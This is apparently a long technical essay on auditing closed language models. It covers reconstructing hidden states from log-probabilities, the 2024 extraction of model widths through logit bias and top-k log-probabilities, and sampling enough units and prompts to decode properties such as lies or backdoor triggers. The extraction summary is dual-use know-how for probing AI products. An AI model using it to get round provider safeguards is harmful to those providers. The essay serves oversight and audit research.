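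The output probabilities lose a direction of h only if moving along it raises every token's score by the same amount. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025) proved that d + 1 log-probabilities, one of them used as a reference for the rest, determine h up to a linear map. The map is invertible as long as the chosen tokens' rows, measured relative to the reference token's row, are linearly independent. For the example model, 8,193 of the 100,000 log-probabilities are enough. A linear decoder should take log-probabilities as its input because raw probabilities aren't a linear function of h.

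### Twenty log-probabilities, or only text

An API that returns log-probabilities at all usually returns only a few of them. With the top 20, the auditor can subtract one from each of the others and get 19 equations of the form

(wᵢ − wₖ)·h = log pᵢ − log pₖ

where wᵢ is token i's row in W. These are 19 linear equations in 8,192 unknowns, which leave h free to vary in 8,173 dimensions. The auditor also learns how much probability is left for all the other tokens, and that each of them scored lower than the twentieth, but that narrows things down only a little. More prompts don't help either, because each one has its own h.

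The auditor can use these equations only if they know W, for instance because the developer fine-tuned a public model and left W unchanged. Without W, the auditor has a short list of numbers for a set of tokens that changes from one prompt to the next.

An API that returns only text reveals even less. If it always picks the most probable token, each token shows only that it had the highest score. If it samples at random, the auditor can estimate token probabilities by repeating a prompt and counting how often each token comes up, but estimating a probability of 1 in 1,000 to within about 10% takes around 100,000 samples.

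### The widths recovered in 2024

In early 2024, some major APIs returned log-probabilities for a few top tokens and offered logit bias, a setting that adds a chosen amount to a token's score. Customers could combine these to reconstruct full score vectors. Carlini and colleagues tested this on five OpenAI models, with the company's permission.

| OpenAI model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of finding W |
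|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Not published, at OpenAI's request | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Not published, at OpenAI's request | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct. For ada and babbage, Carlini and colleagues also recovered W almost exactly, apart from the unknown matrix G.

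Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta independently found the same weakness in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024). They collected nearly 6,000 sets of next-token probabilities from another version of gpt-3.5-turbo, for under $1,000, and saw the singular values drop between the 4,600th and the 4,650th. They guessed that the true width was 4,096, since developers usually choose powers of two and any corrupted outputs would have raised the apparent width. The guess is plausible, but they had no confirmation from OpenAI, unlike Carlini and colleagues.

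None of this comes close to copying a model. In the example model, W would have about 819 million weights, 1.6% as many as the 52 billion in the layers beneath it. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the method beyond that layer, because the rest of the network is nonlinear.

Finlayson and colleagues thought providers might want to leave the weakness in place, because it helps outsiders hold them to account. The d-dimensional space that a model's scores occupy works as a signature. An output from one training checkpoint of a small open model fitted that checkpoint's space but not those of the checkpoints just before and after. A customer could therefore check whether a provider had changed its model. If the outputs change but the space doesn't, the provider may have edited a hidden prompt or retrained only part of the model, whereas a new space suggests it retrained the whole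 model. An auditor could use the same test to check that the model on sale is the one the developer submitted for audit. But the test needs full sets of probabilities, which the public APIs soon made harder to get.

### What APIs return in 2026

OpenAI and Google changed their APIs after Carlini and colleagues warned them. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 2026 most commercial providers showed the log-probability of only the token the model had produced and no longer offered logit bias. *What do your logits know?*, a paper by Apple researchers revised in October 2026, reports that many leading APIs still return log-probabilities for the 20 most likely tokens. The providers' documentation suggests that what an API returns depends on the model and the interface.

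OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove requests for log-probabilities unless they have set the model's reasoning effort to "none". That setting is available on GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but not on GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol, so those two return no log-probabilities. The 2024 attacks may not be the whole reason for this restriction, since a user in the OpenAI forum thread *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?* traces it to o1-preview, the company's first reasoning model.

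Google introduced log-probabilities for Gemini's chosen token and the top alternatives on its Vertex AI platform in July 2025, as Dong announced in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (2025). A developer later reported, in *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)*, that Google's newer interface leaves them out. Anthropic lets customers use Claude through software written for OpenAI's API, but the log-probability field is always empty, according to Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*.

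Even the more restrictive APIs reveal something about a model's size. Ellis and colleagues used only the log-probability of each generated token to estimate the widths of 32 open models, with an average error of 23% and four exact matches. By adding response times, they could also estimate depth and parameter count for models above three billion parameters, with errors of around 53%. For models with billions of parameters, the method needs more than 200 billion tokens, which would cost more than $200,000 at a dollar per million tokens, so an auditor who needs the width would do better to ask for it.

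For most audits, the model's width matters less than the log-probabilities. An auditor of GPT-6 Astra cannot get these from the public API and would have to negotiate for them. It makes sense to ask for the log-probabilities of a fixed list of several thousand tokens instead of the top 20. At two bytes each, 8,193 log-probabilities take up about 16 kilobytes per prompt. The developer would have to accept that the auditor could work out the width from them.

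### What the last layer leaves out

Even a complete set of scores describes only the last layer, which probably holds less information than earlier layers because of the model's structure. Attention at later tokens can use the outputs of earlier layers, but the last layer's output goes only to W. Training therefore shapes the final hidden vector only to predict the next token, and information that the model will need ten tokens later can stay in the middle layers.

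Some of that information appears in the probabilities of longer continuations. *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (2025) arranged these probabilities in a matrix, with a row for each prompt and a column for each possible continuation. The matrix had approximately low rank, which did not follow from z = Wh. So a fairly short list of numbers may capture how a prompt affects the next several tokens, but those numbers summarise the model's behaviour and needn't match the activations of any layer.

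Middle layers usually outperform the last layer in comparisons. *Layer by Layer* (2025) compared three models on standard text tasks and found that some intermediate layer beat the last one on nearly every task. The average gain ranged from 2% to 16%, and the best layer was often about halfway up. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026) found the same pattern in the newer Qwen3, Llama3 and Gemma3 models, where the best layer was on average about 60% of the way up, or around layer 38 in the example model. These comparisons somewhat overstate the middle layers' advantage, because the best of many layers will often beat any single layer partly by luck.

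The properties that interest auditors seem to follow the same pattern. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) reports that sentiment decoders work best in the middle layers and get worse towards the end. It also cites a study of a 28-layer model in which layer 15 worked best for hallucination, persuasion, pessimism, refusal, sycophancy and truthfulness. Lies may be an exception, since Goyal, Cen and Ho could detect them using little more than the layer nearest the output. That could be because a lie concerns what the model is about to say, which the last layer has to represent.

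The Apple researchers compared activations with output scores directly. They showed images to three models that accept both pictures and text, asked whether a certain object was present, and requested a one-word answer. Then they trained linear decoders to recover other facts about the image from the first token of the reply. The decoders used either the activations of whichever layer worked best or the scores of a set of likely tokens. To imitate a public API, the researchers also hid all but the top 20 scores on each prompt and filled in the rest with the lowest visible one. The results for one model, Qwen3-VL-8B, were:

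| Fact about the image | Best layer | Several hundred scores | Top 20 scores | "Yes" and "no" only | No information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the object in question (accuracy) | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Whether a person is present, when the question was about something else (accuracy) | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Number of other objects (average error) | 0.60 | 0.84 | 1.55 | 1.78 | 2.00 |

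The first two facts could be recovered almost as well from several hundred scores as from the best layer, but much less well from only 20 scores. For the count of the other objects, results got worse at both steps. So an auditor who gets a long list of scores may lose little by not seeing the middle layers, at least for simple facts about the input. Assuming the same for sycophancy or truthfulness would be risky, because the evidence there favours the middle layers and none of these studies compared them with output scores.

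## Estimating how many dimensions the activity occupies

An auditor who reads activations directly still misses most of the units in each layer. How much this matters depends mainly on how many independent directions the activity varies in, and much less on how many units the layer has. If every unit in a layer is a weighted sum of the same three quantities, three units are enough to work out those quantities, unless their weights are redundant. A linear decoder can then get as much from those three units as from the whole layer, whether the layer has 100 units or 100,000. But if the activity varied equally in 5,000 directions, the 820 units per layer in the example audit would miss most of it.

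### Counting directions of unequal size

Real activity varies a lot in some directions and a little in many others, so researchers need a count that gives weak directions less weight. They start with the covariance matrix, which holds the variance of each unit across prompts and the covariance of each pair of units. Its eigenvectors are uncorrelated directions of variation, and each eigenvalue λ is the variance along one of them. The participation ratio is

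γ = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

Three directions with a variance of 4 each give a participation ratio of 12²/48 = 3. Adding a fourth direction with a variance of 0.1 raises the rank of the matrix from 3 to 4, but the participation ratio only to 12.1²/48.01 ≈ 3.05. Variances of 10, 1 and 1 give a ratio of about 1.4, because one direction dominates.

*Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which the γ largest directions typically account for 70–80% of the variance. The other directions may still matter to an auditor. If only a few prompts contain a backdoor trigger, the direction that signals the trigger will have little variance and barely affect the participation ratio.

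The participation ratio measures embedding dimensionality, the number of flat dimensions that the activity spans. Jazayeri and Ostojic (2021), in *Interpreting neural computations by examining intrinsic and embedding dimensionality of neural activity*, distinguish this from intrinsic dimensionality, the number of independent variables needed to specify a point. A ring has an intrinsic dimensionality of one, because an angle specifies any point on it. Its embedding dimensionality is two if the ring is flat, and three or more if it is twisted. Perich (2026), in *Dimensionality—neuroscience’s red herring?*, describes an example from rats' grid cells, neurons that help an animal keep track of where it is. The activity of hundreds of these cells spanned about six flat dimensions but lay on the surface of a doughnut, which has only two intrinsic dimensions.

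Embedding dimensionality is easier to estimate than intrinsic dimensionality, and more useful to an auditor with a linear decoder, because the decoder reads along straight lines. Many methods for estimating intrinsic dimensionality use distances between neighbouring points, and the number of inputs they need grows exponentially with the dimensionality. Fadanni, Pacelli and colleagues (2026) explain in *Exploring neural manifolds across a wide range of intrinsic dimensions* that these methods usually fail above about ten dimensions, though their own method needs far fewer inputs.

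### Why small samples give low numbers

The participation ratio of a sample is usually lower than that of the full system. Chun and colleagues derived an approximate law for a recording of P inputs and Q units:

1/γ(measured) ≈ 1/P + 1/Q + 1/γ

Suppose one layer in the example audit has a true dimensionality of 200. With 2,000 prompts and 820 units, the right-hand side is 0.0005 + 0.00122 + 0.005 = 0.00672, so the auditor measures about 149. With the same number of prompts but only 100 units, the auditor measures about 65. The total number of units doesn't appear in the law, but the size of the sample limits the dimensionality the auditor can measure. Even if the activity varied in an unlimited number of directions, 820 units and 2,000 prompts would give no more than about 582.

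The law assumes that P, Q and γ are all large, and that the inputs and units are independent random draws from a practically infinite supply. It also assumes that all inputs produce activity of about the same overall size, and that all units are about equally active overall.

A model's layer is not infinite. If the auditor reads all 8,192 units, no sampling of units takes place, so the 1/Q term vanishes and only the limited number of prompts lowers the result. For a random sample, the term shrinks to about 1/Q − 1/8,192. With 820 units this raises the expected measurement from 149 to 152, so the simpler law is accurate enough at 10% coverage. It gives these values for 2,000 prompts:

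| True dimensionality | Measured with 100 units | Measured with 820 units | Measured with all 8,192 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 33 | 46 | 49 |
| 200 | 65 | 149 | 182 |
| 1,000 | 87 | 368 | 667 |

With 100 units, an auditor could hardly tell a layer with 200 dimensions from one with 1,000. But the layers' estimated dimensionalities stay in the same order if the auditor uses the same number of units and prompts for each. *Stimulus-Driven Population Activity Patterns in Macaque Primary Visual Cortex* (2016) supports this with recordings of 61 neurons in one monkey and 81 in another, made while the monkeys were shown three films. The order of the films by dimensionality stayed the same over a wide range of smaller samples.

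### Correcting the estimate

An auditor who trusts the assumptions can subtract 1/P and 1/Q from the measured 1/γ. Chun and colleagues also offer an estimator that doesn't require prompts or units to be equally active.

The estimator removes the source of the bias. Apart from the step that subtracts each unit's mean, the denominator of the participation ratio is an average of products, each of which multiplies the activations of two units on two prompts. When both the units and the prompts differ, the product can be positive or negative, and in high-dimensional activity these products mostly cancel out. But when a prompt or a unit is paired with itself, the product is a square and can't be negative. These self-pairs make up 1/P of the prompt pairs and 1/Q of the unit pairs, which gives the two terms in the law. Their effect would be negligible in a very large matrix, but in a small sample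 they inflate the denominator and lower the participation ratio.

Chun and colleagues therefore average only over distinct prompts and distinct units in both the numerator and the denominator. This makes both averages unbiased, though their ratio still has a slight bias that is noticeable only in very small samples. In a simulation with 50 true dimensions, 200 inputs and 100 units, the ordinary estimate should be about 29 according to the law, while the corrected estimate came out close to 50.

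They also tested the estimator on a Llama 3 language model, using 483 sentences in each of nine languages. They read all 4,096 units in a layer at the last token of each sentence, then discarded sentences at random to see how the estimates changed. The ordinary estimate fell as the sample shrank, but the corrected one was much more stable. With a tenth of the sentences, the ordinary estimate was far too low throughout the model, though it still showed dimensionality rising towards the middle layers and then falling. The corrected estimate also showed finer differences between layers.

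This test covers missing prompts but not missing units, which are the example auditor's bigger problem. The evidence on missing units comes from four datasets of brain recordings from mice, macaques and humans. The corrected estimate hardly changed when Chun and colleagues dropped either images or recorded units. Nobody knows the true dimensionality of those brain areas, so only the simulations show that the estimator is accurate.

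The estimator can also remove the effect of noise if the auditor records everything twice and the errors in the two recordings are independent. Recording twice wouldn't help with a developer's rounding, which produces the same error each time.

A few very active units can distort the estimate further, and transformers often have such units. A more general version of the law accounts for this by replacing the 1/Q term with 1/(Qψ), where ψ is the effective fraction of units with large activity. If ψ is a quarter, 820 units count as only 205.

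When a few units have extremely high variance, the estimate can depend on which units happen to be drawn. Suppose that eight of a layer's 8,192 units vary independently, each with 1,000 times the variance of an ordinary unit, while the variance of the others is spread equally over 200 directions. The eight units account for about half of the total variance, and the layer's participation ratio is about 31. A random draw of 820 units has a 43% chance of missing all eight, and the auditor then measures a participation ratio of about 149. If the draw includes one of them, the auditor measures about 3. The corrected estimator can't solve this, because the auditor has only one draw, which may include none of the high-variance units.

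The auditor could ask the developer for the variance of every unit in the layer, which is only 8,192 numbers. Alternatively, the auditor could divide each unit's activations by their standard deviation before estimating dimensionality. This stops any single unit from dominating the estimate, but the result is the dimensionality of the rescaled activity, not the original.

### The dispute over the brain

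Neuroscientists have reported very different dimensionalities for brain activity. According to Perich, studies from the early 2000s onward, in circuits ranging from the locust's olfactory system to the monkey's prefrontal cortex, found that a few components could explain most of the activity of dozens to hundreds of neurons. Studies of simple tasks typically found about ten dimensions or fewer.

Larger recordings gave different results. *High-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex* (Stringer, Pachitariu and colleagues, 2019) found that when mice viewed natural images, the variance of the nth component of the neural responses fell roughly as 1/n, a slow decline with no obvious point at which to stop counting. *Simultaneous, cortex-wide and cellular-resolution neuronal population dynamics reveal an unbounded scaling* (Manley, Demas and colleagues, 2024) reported recordings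 of a million neurons across the mouse cortex. Half of the variance lay in sixteen dimensions related to behaviour, but the total number of dimensions kept growing with the number of neurons, with no sign of a limit.

Differences between tasks explain part of the gap. When an animal repeats a few similar movements, its neural activity tends to vary in only a few ways, a limit that theorists call neural task complexity. The number of stimuli matters too. Fadanni and colleagues report that in the data from Stringer's group, linear methods give about 30 dimensions for 32 stimuli and about 1,000 for 2,800 images. Subtracting the mean leaves at most 31 dimensions for 32 stimuli. Likewise, an auditor who writes 2,000 variations on one question may find few dimensions in a layer that would show many more on varied prompts.

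Short recordings also lower the estimated number of dimensions. A cortical neuron's activity often stays correlated with itself for about 100 milliseconds, and a reaching movement lasts about a second, so one reach provides only about ten independent samples, however many neurons the researchers record. In an audit, the number of separate prompts limits the estimate in the same way. Reading 500 tokens of a single prompt would probably reveal fewer dimensions than reading 500 different prompts, because neighbouring tokens share most of their context.

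Some of the growth in dimensionality with neuron number is also expected from small samples. Mazzucato, Fontanini and La Camera (2016), in *Stimuli reduce the dimensionality of cortical activity*, found that dimensionality grew linearly with the number of neurons in small groups recorded from rats. They also calculated the dimensionality expected in larger groups. If N neurons have equal variance and every pair has the same correlation ρ, the participation ratio is N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ²). For a correlation of 0.1, this gives 9 dimensions for 10 neurons, 50 for 100 and 99 for 10,000, and it never exceeds 100. A researcher with only ten neurons would see nearly linear growth and no sign of the limit.

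Dahmen, Recanatesi and colleagues (2026) found such a levelling-off in the mouse visual cortex in *Strong and localized recurrence controls the dimensionality of neural activity*. They calculated from the variances and covariances of a few hundred neurons that the participation ratio stops growing at a few thousand neurons. They checked the method on separate recordings of up to 10,000 neurons in the frontal cortex by predicting the participation ratio of the full recording from random samples of 275 neurons. The true value was on average within one standard deviation of the prediction, and that standard deviation was typically 28% of the true value. An auditor could extrapolate from 820 units in the same way if those units are representative of the layer.

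This seems to contradict the unlimited growth that Manley and colleagues found, but Dahmen's group studied local circuits in mice that saw only a grey screen, while Manley's recordings covered the cortex.

The estimate can also depend heavily on the choice of measure. If variance falls exactly as 1/n over 8,192 directions, the participation ratio is only 56, but it takes about 1,200 directions to reach 80% of the variance. Extending the same pattern to a million directions raises the participation ratio only to 126. Two researchers could therefore look at the same data and disagree about whether the activity is low-dimensional. An auditor's report should name the measure and describe the prompts whenever it gives a dimensionality.

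Perich argues that there is probably no real disagreement, since activity can have many embedding dimensions and few intrinsic ones. This explains the grid cell results but not the mouse responses to images. Fadanni and colleagues re-analysed the mouse data with a method designed for curved shapes and still found that the responses were high-dimensional.

### Random networks give similar numbers

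Networks with random connections can produce low-dimensional activity, so low dimensionality alone does not show that a network's connections are specially organised. Zhao, Pasek and Nemenman (2026), in *Random neural networks match observed dimensionality of neural population recordings*, modelled 800 neurons with random connection strengths. Once they allowed for short recordings and for input from outside the network, the model's dimensionality was as low as that measured in monkeys' motor areas during reaches in eight directions. The model did not match the data over the shortest time spans, where the details of single neurons probably matter more.

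The match is only weak evidence that motor areas are wired at random. At these recording lengths, the model's predictions vary by only about three dimensions across input strengths, and independent neurons would give only a slightly different result. But the match does show that researchers can't infer organised wiring from a low number of dimensions alone. Zhao and colleagues suggest measures that depend more on the wiring, such as how far the main directions of fluctuation turn when the input changes. In their model, two inputs could produce similar average activity but fluctuations around it in very different directions.

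Their networks are recurrent (the neurons feed back into one another over time), so the specific numbers don't apply to transformers, but estimates for transformers also need a baseline. If an auditor finds 200 dimensions in a layer, the natural comparison is the number found in an untrained copy of the model, with random weights, on the same prompts. Darade and Thorat used the same control for their decoders. A developer could supply readings from an untrained copy without revealing anything about the trained weights.

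### Comparing a closed model with an open one

An auditor might want to measure how similar a closed model is to an open one, for example if they suspect the developer built one from the other. The two models' units don't correspond, so researchers compare how the models' activations vary across the same prompts. Centered kernel alignment (CKA), a common score, calculates how similar each model's activations are for every pair of prompts, then measures how well the two models' similarities agree. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) compares the main directions of variation instead.

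*Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* (Kang, Canatar and Chung, 2025) showed that both scores are too low when researchers record few neurons. The strongest directions estimated from a sample stay close to the true ones, but weaker ones mix with each other until they hold almost no information about the originals.

For CKA, the sampling law gives a rough idea of the size of the error. If the auditor reads the open model in full and samples only the closed one, the score shrinks by a factor of about

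√[(1/γ + 1/P) / (1/γ + 1/P + 1/Q)]

With 200 true dimensions and 2,000 prompts, two identical layers would score about 0.90 instead of 1 if the auditor had 820 units from the closed model, and about 0.60 if the auditor had 100. An auditor unaware of the bias could mistake the 0.60 for proof that the models differ.

Missing units can also change which of several models looks most similar. Kang and colleagues simulated a brain and two models, with 200 stimuli and 30 recorded neurons. The first model resembled the brain in the three strongest directions, and the second in the next three. The second had the higher CCA score when every neuron was included, but with only 30 neurons the weaker directions blurred and the first scored higher. CKA should be less prone to this reversal, because sampling the closed model shrinks its score with every fully read open model by about the same factor.

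Kang and colleagues developed a correction that assumes the true variances follow a power law. It estimates how steeply they fall, calculates how much the sampled directions have blurred, and infers the most likely true similarity. In simulations comparing identical systems, it recovered scores close to 1 from about 20 neurons. When they applied it to 20 of 103 neurons from the primate visual area V2, it raised the models' similarity scores with the brain. The true scores are unknown, so this doesn't show that the corrected ones are right. The correction also recovers only the strongest directions, and the variances in a language model's layer may not follow a power law, especially if a few units dominate.

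The auditor can run a simpler check on an open model by drawing 820 of its units at random, comparing them with that model's full layer on the audit's prompts, and repeating this with many draws. This gives the range of scores to expect from a perfect match when only 820 units are visible. If the closed model scores well below that range, missing units are unlikely to be the reason.

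## Choosing how many units, layers and prompts to record

The example audit yields 3,280 numbers per prompt, from 820 units in each of four layers at a single token. The auditor could ask for the same amount of data from more layers with fewer units in each, or from more tokens with fewer prompts. Neuroscientists have a similar choice between recording more neurons and running more trials. A theory from their field gives formulas for how many neurons and trials are enough, as long as the activity is spread over many neurons.

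### Neural task complexity

A simple, repetitive task limits the number of directions in which an animal's neural activity can vary. Gao and Ganguli quantified this limit and called it neural task complexity (NTC).

Gao, Trautmann and colleagues (2017), in *A theory of multineuronal dimensionality, dynamics and measurement*, calculated it for two monkeys reaching in eight directions. The task has two parameters, time and angle. Each one covers a range L and has a correlation length λ, which is how far the parameter has to change before the activity looks appreciably different. The formula for this task is

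NTC = (2/π) × (L₁/λ₁) × (L₂/λ₂)

One monkey's reaches lasted about 600 milliseconds, with a correlation length of 126 milliseconds. The reach angle covered a full circle, 2π radians, with a correlation length of 1.82 radians. The NTC for this monkey is therefore (2/π) × 4.76 × 3.45 ≈ 10.5. The other monkey's NTC was 8.6.

Gao and colleagues proved that the dimensionality D, measured by the participation ratio, can exceed neither the number of recorded neurons M nor the NTC:

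D ≤ min(M, NTC)

The first monkey's 109 neurons had a dimensionality of 7.1, and the second's 42 neurons had one of 4.6. Both values are far below the number of neurons but fairly close to the NTC. Gao and colleagues predicted that recording all 500 million or so neurons in the motor cortex would not raise the dimensionality above 10.5 for the first monkey and 8.6 for the second. They could test this only by discarding up to two thirds of the recorded neurons, which left the dimensionality largely unchanged. Levina and colleagues note that the theory requires the unrecorded neurons to be statistically similar to the recorded ones.

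The dimensionality of activity is sometimes well below the bound. Gao and colleagues simulated a network with an NTC of about 102 but a dimensionality of only 40, because its connections amplified a few patterns much more than the rest. Comparing D with M and the NTC helps show what is limiting the measurement. If D is close to M, researchers may need more neurons. If D is close to the NTC, they need a more varied task. If D is far below both, something in the circuit itself is limiting it.

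This reasoning influenced later experiments. According to the Simons Foundation's *The Dimension Question*, the neuroscientist Kenneth Harris heard Ganguli present the theory in 2015 and began to consider what it would take to test whether cortical activity is truly low-dimensional. Harris later co-authored the study by Stringer, Pachitariu and colleagues that found high-dimensional responses to natural images in mice.

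Prompts rarely vary smoothly along a few parameters, so an auditor will usually need the version of the theory for separate stimuli, where the NTC is the number of stimuli. For 2,000 unrelated prompts, the NTC is 2,000, which is a very loose bound. But if the auditor makes 2,000 prompts by varying two quantities in one template, the NTC could be a few dozen. Reading more units would then reveal almost nothing new, and the auditor would learn more by writing different prompts.

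### How many units preserve the geometry

A recording can have the right number of dimensions and still distort the distances between activity patterns. Gao and colleagues measured this distortion by comparing the distance between each pair of patterns in the sample, after rescaling, with the distance in the full population. The error ε is the largest relative difference over all pairs. To keep it below a chosen value with 95% probability, it is enough to record

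M = (K/ε²) × (c₁ log NTC + c₂ log N + c₃)

neurons, where K is the number of task parameters, N is the total number of neurons, and the c's are constants. The important feature is the logarithm. A task with ten times the NTC doesn't require ten times as many neurons, only a fixed number more.

Gao and Ganguli's 2015 review gives the required number of units as (1/ε) × K log(NTC). The 2017 paper has 1/ε², as do the random projection theorems it derives the result from, so the review probably omitted the square by mistake. With the square, reducing the error from 20% to 10% takes four times as many units, not twice as many.

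The 2017 paper also estimates the constants from simulations. Once N reached about 10,000, adding more neurons to the simulated population made no further difference, and the requirement came down to

M ≈ (log₁₀ NTC + 3.5K) / ε²

K no longer multiplies the logarithm here, because each added parameter already raises the NTC. For a monkey reaching to any point on a sphere, with K = 3 and an NTC of about 25, keeping the error to 20% requires recording roughly 300 neurons.

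For prompts that vary in two quantities, with an NTC of 26, the formula gives an error of about 10% for 820 units and 29% for 100 units. Recording 820 units should therefore be enough for an auditor who wants to know which prompts in a simple family a model treats as similar.

### Units and prompts can replace each other

The monkey results used averages over many trials. Gao and Ganguli also studied single trials, in which each neuron's response is noisy and the researcher sees each of P stimuli once. They found that researchers can estimate the dimensionality K of the activity and decode the stimuli accurately if, roughly,

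M > K, P > K and SNR × √(MP) > K

SNR is the signal-to-noise ratio of a single neuron. The total number of neurons in the circuit doesn't appear in any of these conditions.

Suppose K = 20 and SNR = 0.1. Then √(MP) must exceed 200, so MP must exceed 40,000. With 100 units, the auditor needs more than 400 prompts. With 820 units, 49 prompts are enough.

These numbers are too optimistic, because the short condition assumes that M and P are both much larger than K. Gao and Ganguli also give a longer condition without that assumption. For a layer of 8,192 units, it requires about 5,400 prompts if the auditor records 100 units, or about 300 prompts if the auditor records 820. The example audit records 820 units per layer on 2,000 prompts, so it meets both conditions by a wide margin. An auditor who records far fewer units should use the longer condition.

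What counts as noise is less clear in a language model, since the same prompt gives nearly the same activations every time. For a decoder, the noise is mostly variation unrelated to the property of interest, such as a prompt's topic or length. The theory treats noise as a property of each neuron, but many units may respond to the same topic. The conditions are therefore a rough guide to the size of an audit, and meeting them doesn't guarantee that it will work.

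### When a feature sits on a few units

All of these results assume that the activity is randomly oriented, meaning that its main directions have no special relationship to individual units. If the directions do have such a relationship, a random sample of units can completely miss something important.

Suppose a feature, such as a signal that the prompt contains a false statement, appears on only s of a layer's units. Recording a random tenth of the layer's units will miss all s of them with probability about 0.9^s, which is 90% for one unit, 35% for ten and 1% for 44.

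A feature spread evenly over the layer can't be missed in this way, but it is harder to detect from fewer units. Let d′ be the distance between the average decoder scores of prompts with and without the feature, measured in standard deviations of the noise. If the noise in each unit is independent, every unit adds equally to d′². Recording a tenth of the units then leaves a tenth of d′², so d′ is multiplied by √0.1 ≈ 0.32. A d′ of 6, which allows 99.9% accuracy, falls to 1.9, which allows 83%. The loss is smaller if the units share noise that resembles the signal, because averaging over the full layer doesn't remove that noise either.

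Gao and colleagues tested the assumption on the monkey recordings. They needed nearly the same number of single neurons as random weighted sums of all the recorded neurons to reach a given accuracy. In simulations with sparser activity, the required number of neurons was higher but still grew with the logarithm of the task's size.

For language models, the assumption seems to be nearly but not exactly true. de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, compared 12 models with up to about three billion parameters on 627 sentences. They matched each unit in one model to the most similar unit in another, then measured the correlation between matched units on sentences not used for matching. Next they rotated the activations at random, which preserves every distance but replaces each unit with a mixture of all the units. If single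 units had no special meaning, the correlation would have stayed the same. Instead, it fell for every pair of models, from an average of 0.27 to 0.25. Single units also matched brain responses and linguistic features better than random mixtures did.

The small drop suggests that a random sample of units behaves much like a random mixture for most of a layer's activity. But an average over thousands of units is little guide to one rare feature, and some features depend on only a few units. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) cites earlier work that found neurons with a single recognisable meaning by training decoders on one neuron at a time. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that about 100 neurons were enough to control whether a model made its verbs agree with their subjects.

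Arora and colleagues studied neurons inside the feed-forward parts of the layers, while the example auditor reads the residual stream. A feed-forward neuron applies its own nonlinear function to its input, which makes training more likely to give it a specific role. The residual stream mostly adds vectors together, so its individual units are less likely to take on such roles. An auditor who samples feed-forward neurons should therefore worry more about missing a feature than one who samples the residual stream.

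Features may also have to share units because there are so many of them. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) shows mathematically that a layer can hold exponentially more features than it has neurons, in a form that later layers can read linearly, as long as few features are active at once. Sharing makes a sample unlikely to miss a feature completely, but it makes features harder to tell apart in the sample. The cosine similarity between two random directions typically has a magnitude of about 0.011 in 8,192 dimensions and about 0.035 on a sample of 820 units, so each active feature interferes more with reading the others.

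### Random projections

Recording random projections instead of single units solves the problem of concentrated features. Each projection is a randomly weighted sum of all 8,192 units in the layer, and 820 projections take up as much data as 820 units. Gao and colleagues wrote in 2017 that neuroscientists did not yet make this kind of measurement, but in a model it takes only one matrix multiplication.

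Let v be the difference between a layer's activations on two prompts, and draw the weights r₁, r₂, … independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. One projection of the difference is

r₁v₁ + r₂v₂ + … + r_N v_N

This sum has mean 0 and variance v₁² + v₂² + … + v_N², which is the squared length of v. For a given length, the variance is the same whether v is concentrated on one unit or spread over all of them. Averaging the squares of 820 projections estimates the squared length to within about 5% for a typical pair of prompts.

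The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma extends this to all pairs of prompts at once. A standard version of it says that n points can keep all their squared distances within a fraction ε if the number of projections is at least

4 ln n / (ε²/2 − ε³/3)

For 2,000 prompts and an error of 30%, the formula gives 30.4/0.036 ≈ 845 projections. It doesn't include the layer's width, so the same number would be enough for a layer of a million units. The formula guarantees only that some set of 845 projections works. For a random set to work with at least 95% probability, the same proof requires about 1,010. These are worst-case figures for two million pairs of prompts, and 820 projections would probably be enough in practice.

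Projections make the result less dependent on luck, though they don't provide more information on average. If a feature with a d′ of 6 sits on a single unit, a random tenth of the units has a 10% chance of including that unit and otherwise contains no information about the feature. With 820 projections, the auditor always gets a d′ of about 1.9, assuming independent noise of equal size in every unit. An auditor looking for one particular danger will usually prefer the weaker but certain signal.

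Units with very high variance add noise to every projection. The developer can divide each unit by its standard deviation before projecting, or the decoder can learn to cancel the few directions involved. The auditor can't trace a projection back to single units, so they can't study what a particular unit does, though this doesn't matter for decoding.

### Tests of random subsets

The theory doesn't say how many units a particular task needs. Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2023), in *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations*, measured this in image models by training linear decoders on random subsets of the layer just before the output. They reported what fraction of the units they could discard while keeping 90% of the full layer's accuracy. It ranged from 95%, for two of the models on the easier tasks, to only 20% for one model on recognising flowers. The picture is clearer when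 these fractions are converted into numbers of units:

| Model | Units in the layer | Units needed for 10 kinds of object | For 37 pet breeds | For 100 kinds of object | For 102 kinds of flower |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 4,096 | 205 | 205 | 819 | 819 |
| ResNet50 | 2,048 | 205 | 205 | 1,024 | 1,638 |
| ViT-S/32 | 384 | 115 | 115 | 192 | 192 |

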